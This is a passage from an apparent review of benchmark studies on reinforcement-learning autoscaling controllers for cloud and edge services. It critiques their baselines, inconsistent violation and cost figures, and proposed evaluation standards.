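*ARGOS* (2026), which tests learned controllers for services spread across cloud and edge machines, supports the idea that learning helps most under stress. PPO and DQN beat a reactive threshold rule by a wide margin when resources were under sustained pressure, but the rule was competitive otherwise. A table-based Q-learner did worse than the threshold rule. However, all three learned controllers scored below the best fixed setting, so the experiment would have looked like a clear success for deep reinforcement learning only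 if the threshold rule had been the sole baseline.

### Numbers that do not fit the description

RLScale-Bench's violation figures don't match their stated unit, and the paper doesn't explain why. Zhang and colleagues define violations as the number of steps that miss a limit, and each test run has 240 steps. But DDPG averaged 988.6 violations on rising traffic and more than 240 on three other workloads. The rule's 10.8 violations on wandering traffic are also odd, because a count that doesn't vary between seeds should be a whole number.

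The reported costs have a similar fault. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, one replica costs $2.40 over a run, but the reported cost of DDPG's single replica is $0.0011.

Comparisons between controllers may still hold. Reported costs are roughly proportional to the number of replicas, so "24% more" still makes sense. If the violations are rates per 1,000 steps, which would fit the numbers, "54% fewer" holds too. But an operator could not tell whether the rule missed its limits in 12.5% or 3% of steps on bursty traffic, which could decide whether the learned controller is worth having.

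### Whether better standards would settle the disputes

Khilji and colleagues propose that a valid evaluation combine simulation with tests on a real cluster shared by several users, and draw its workloads from several kinds of production trace. It should include the controllers operators run and report each operational measure separately. They want researchers to justify their baselines and disturbances before testing, release enough material for others to repeat the work, and publish negative results. Zhang and colleagues ask for calibrated baselines with documented tuning, workloads held back from training, and results from several seeds.

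Of these requirements, releasing code and logs has the clearest benefit. Anyone can read the 90 lines of code that show how dynamic\_partition works. With step-by-step logs from RLScale-Bench, a reader could probably resolve the questions about its violation counts in an afternoon.

Registering a test in advance is useful, but the test can still be a poor one. Khilji and colleagues registered their nine predictions carefully, yet they say the count of seven failures is uninformative because the baselines were poor. The plan to repeat the Rossi tests with a second baseline and vary the size of each disturbance did help.

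Requiring a production-grade baseline does not specify how to configure it. The Rossi result under delay depends on whether the target is 50% or 60%, and both are plausible production settings. Researchers could tune the rule and the learned controller on the same past traffic, with the same number of trials, and then test both on later traffic, but neither group did this.

Reporting each measure separately would have shown Rossi's frequent reconfigurations, which barely affect its cost function. It would not settle whether PPO or the rule is better on bursty traffic, because one is cheaper and the other has fewer violations. Choosing between them requires either a comparison at equal cost or an operator who can state how many violations are acceptable.

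The most serious objection to both studies is that they rely on simulators. Testing on real clusters would address this, but real clusters are expensive and, like Puffer's live traffic, noisy, so it might be hard to confirm a margin as small as 3%. Running the same jobs in the same order under each controller would remove some of the noise.

The evidence also covers only three systems, and the two that use neural networks come from overlapping research teams. Khilji and colleagues, who ran the tests, argue that the underlying problem is institutional, because journals and conferences reward gains over convenient baselines. They showed experimentally that baselines can be misleading, but they did not survey published papers or reviewers' decisions, so their explanation is plausible but untested.
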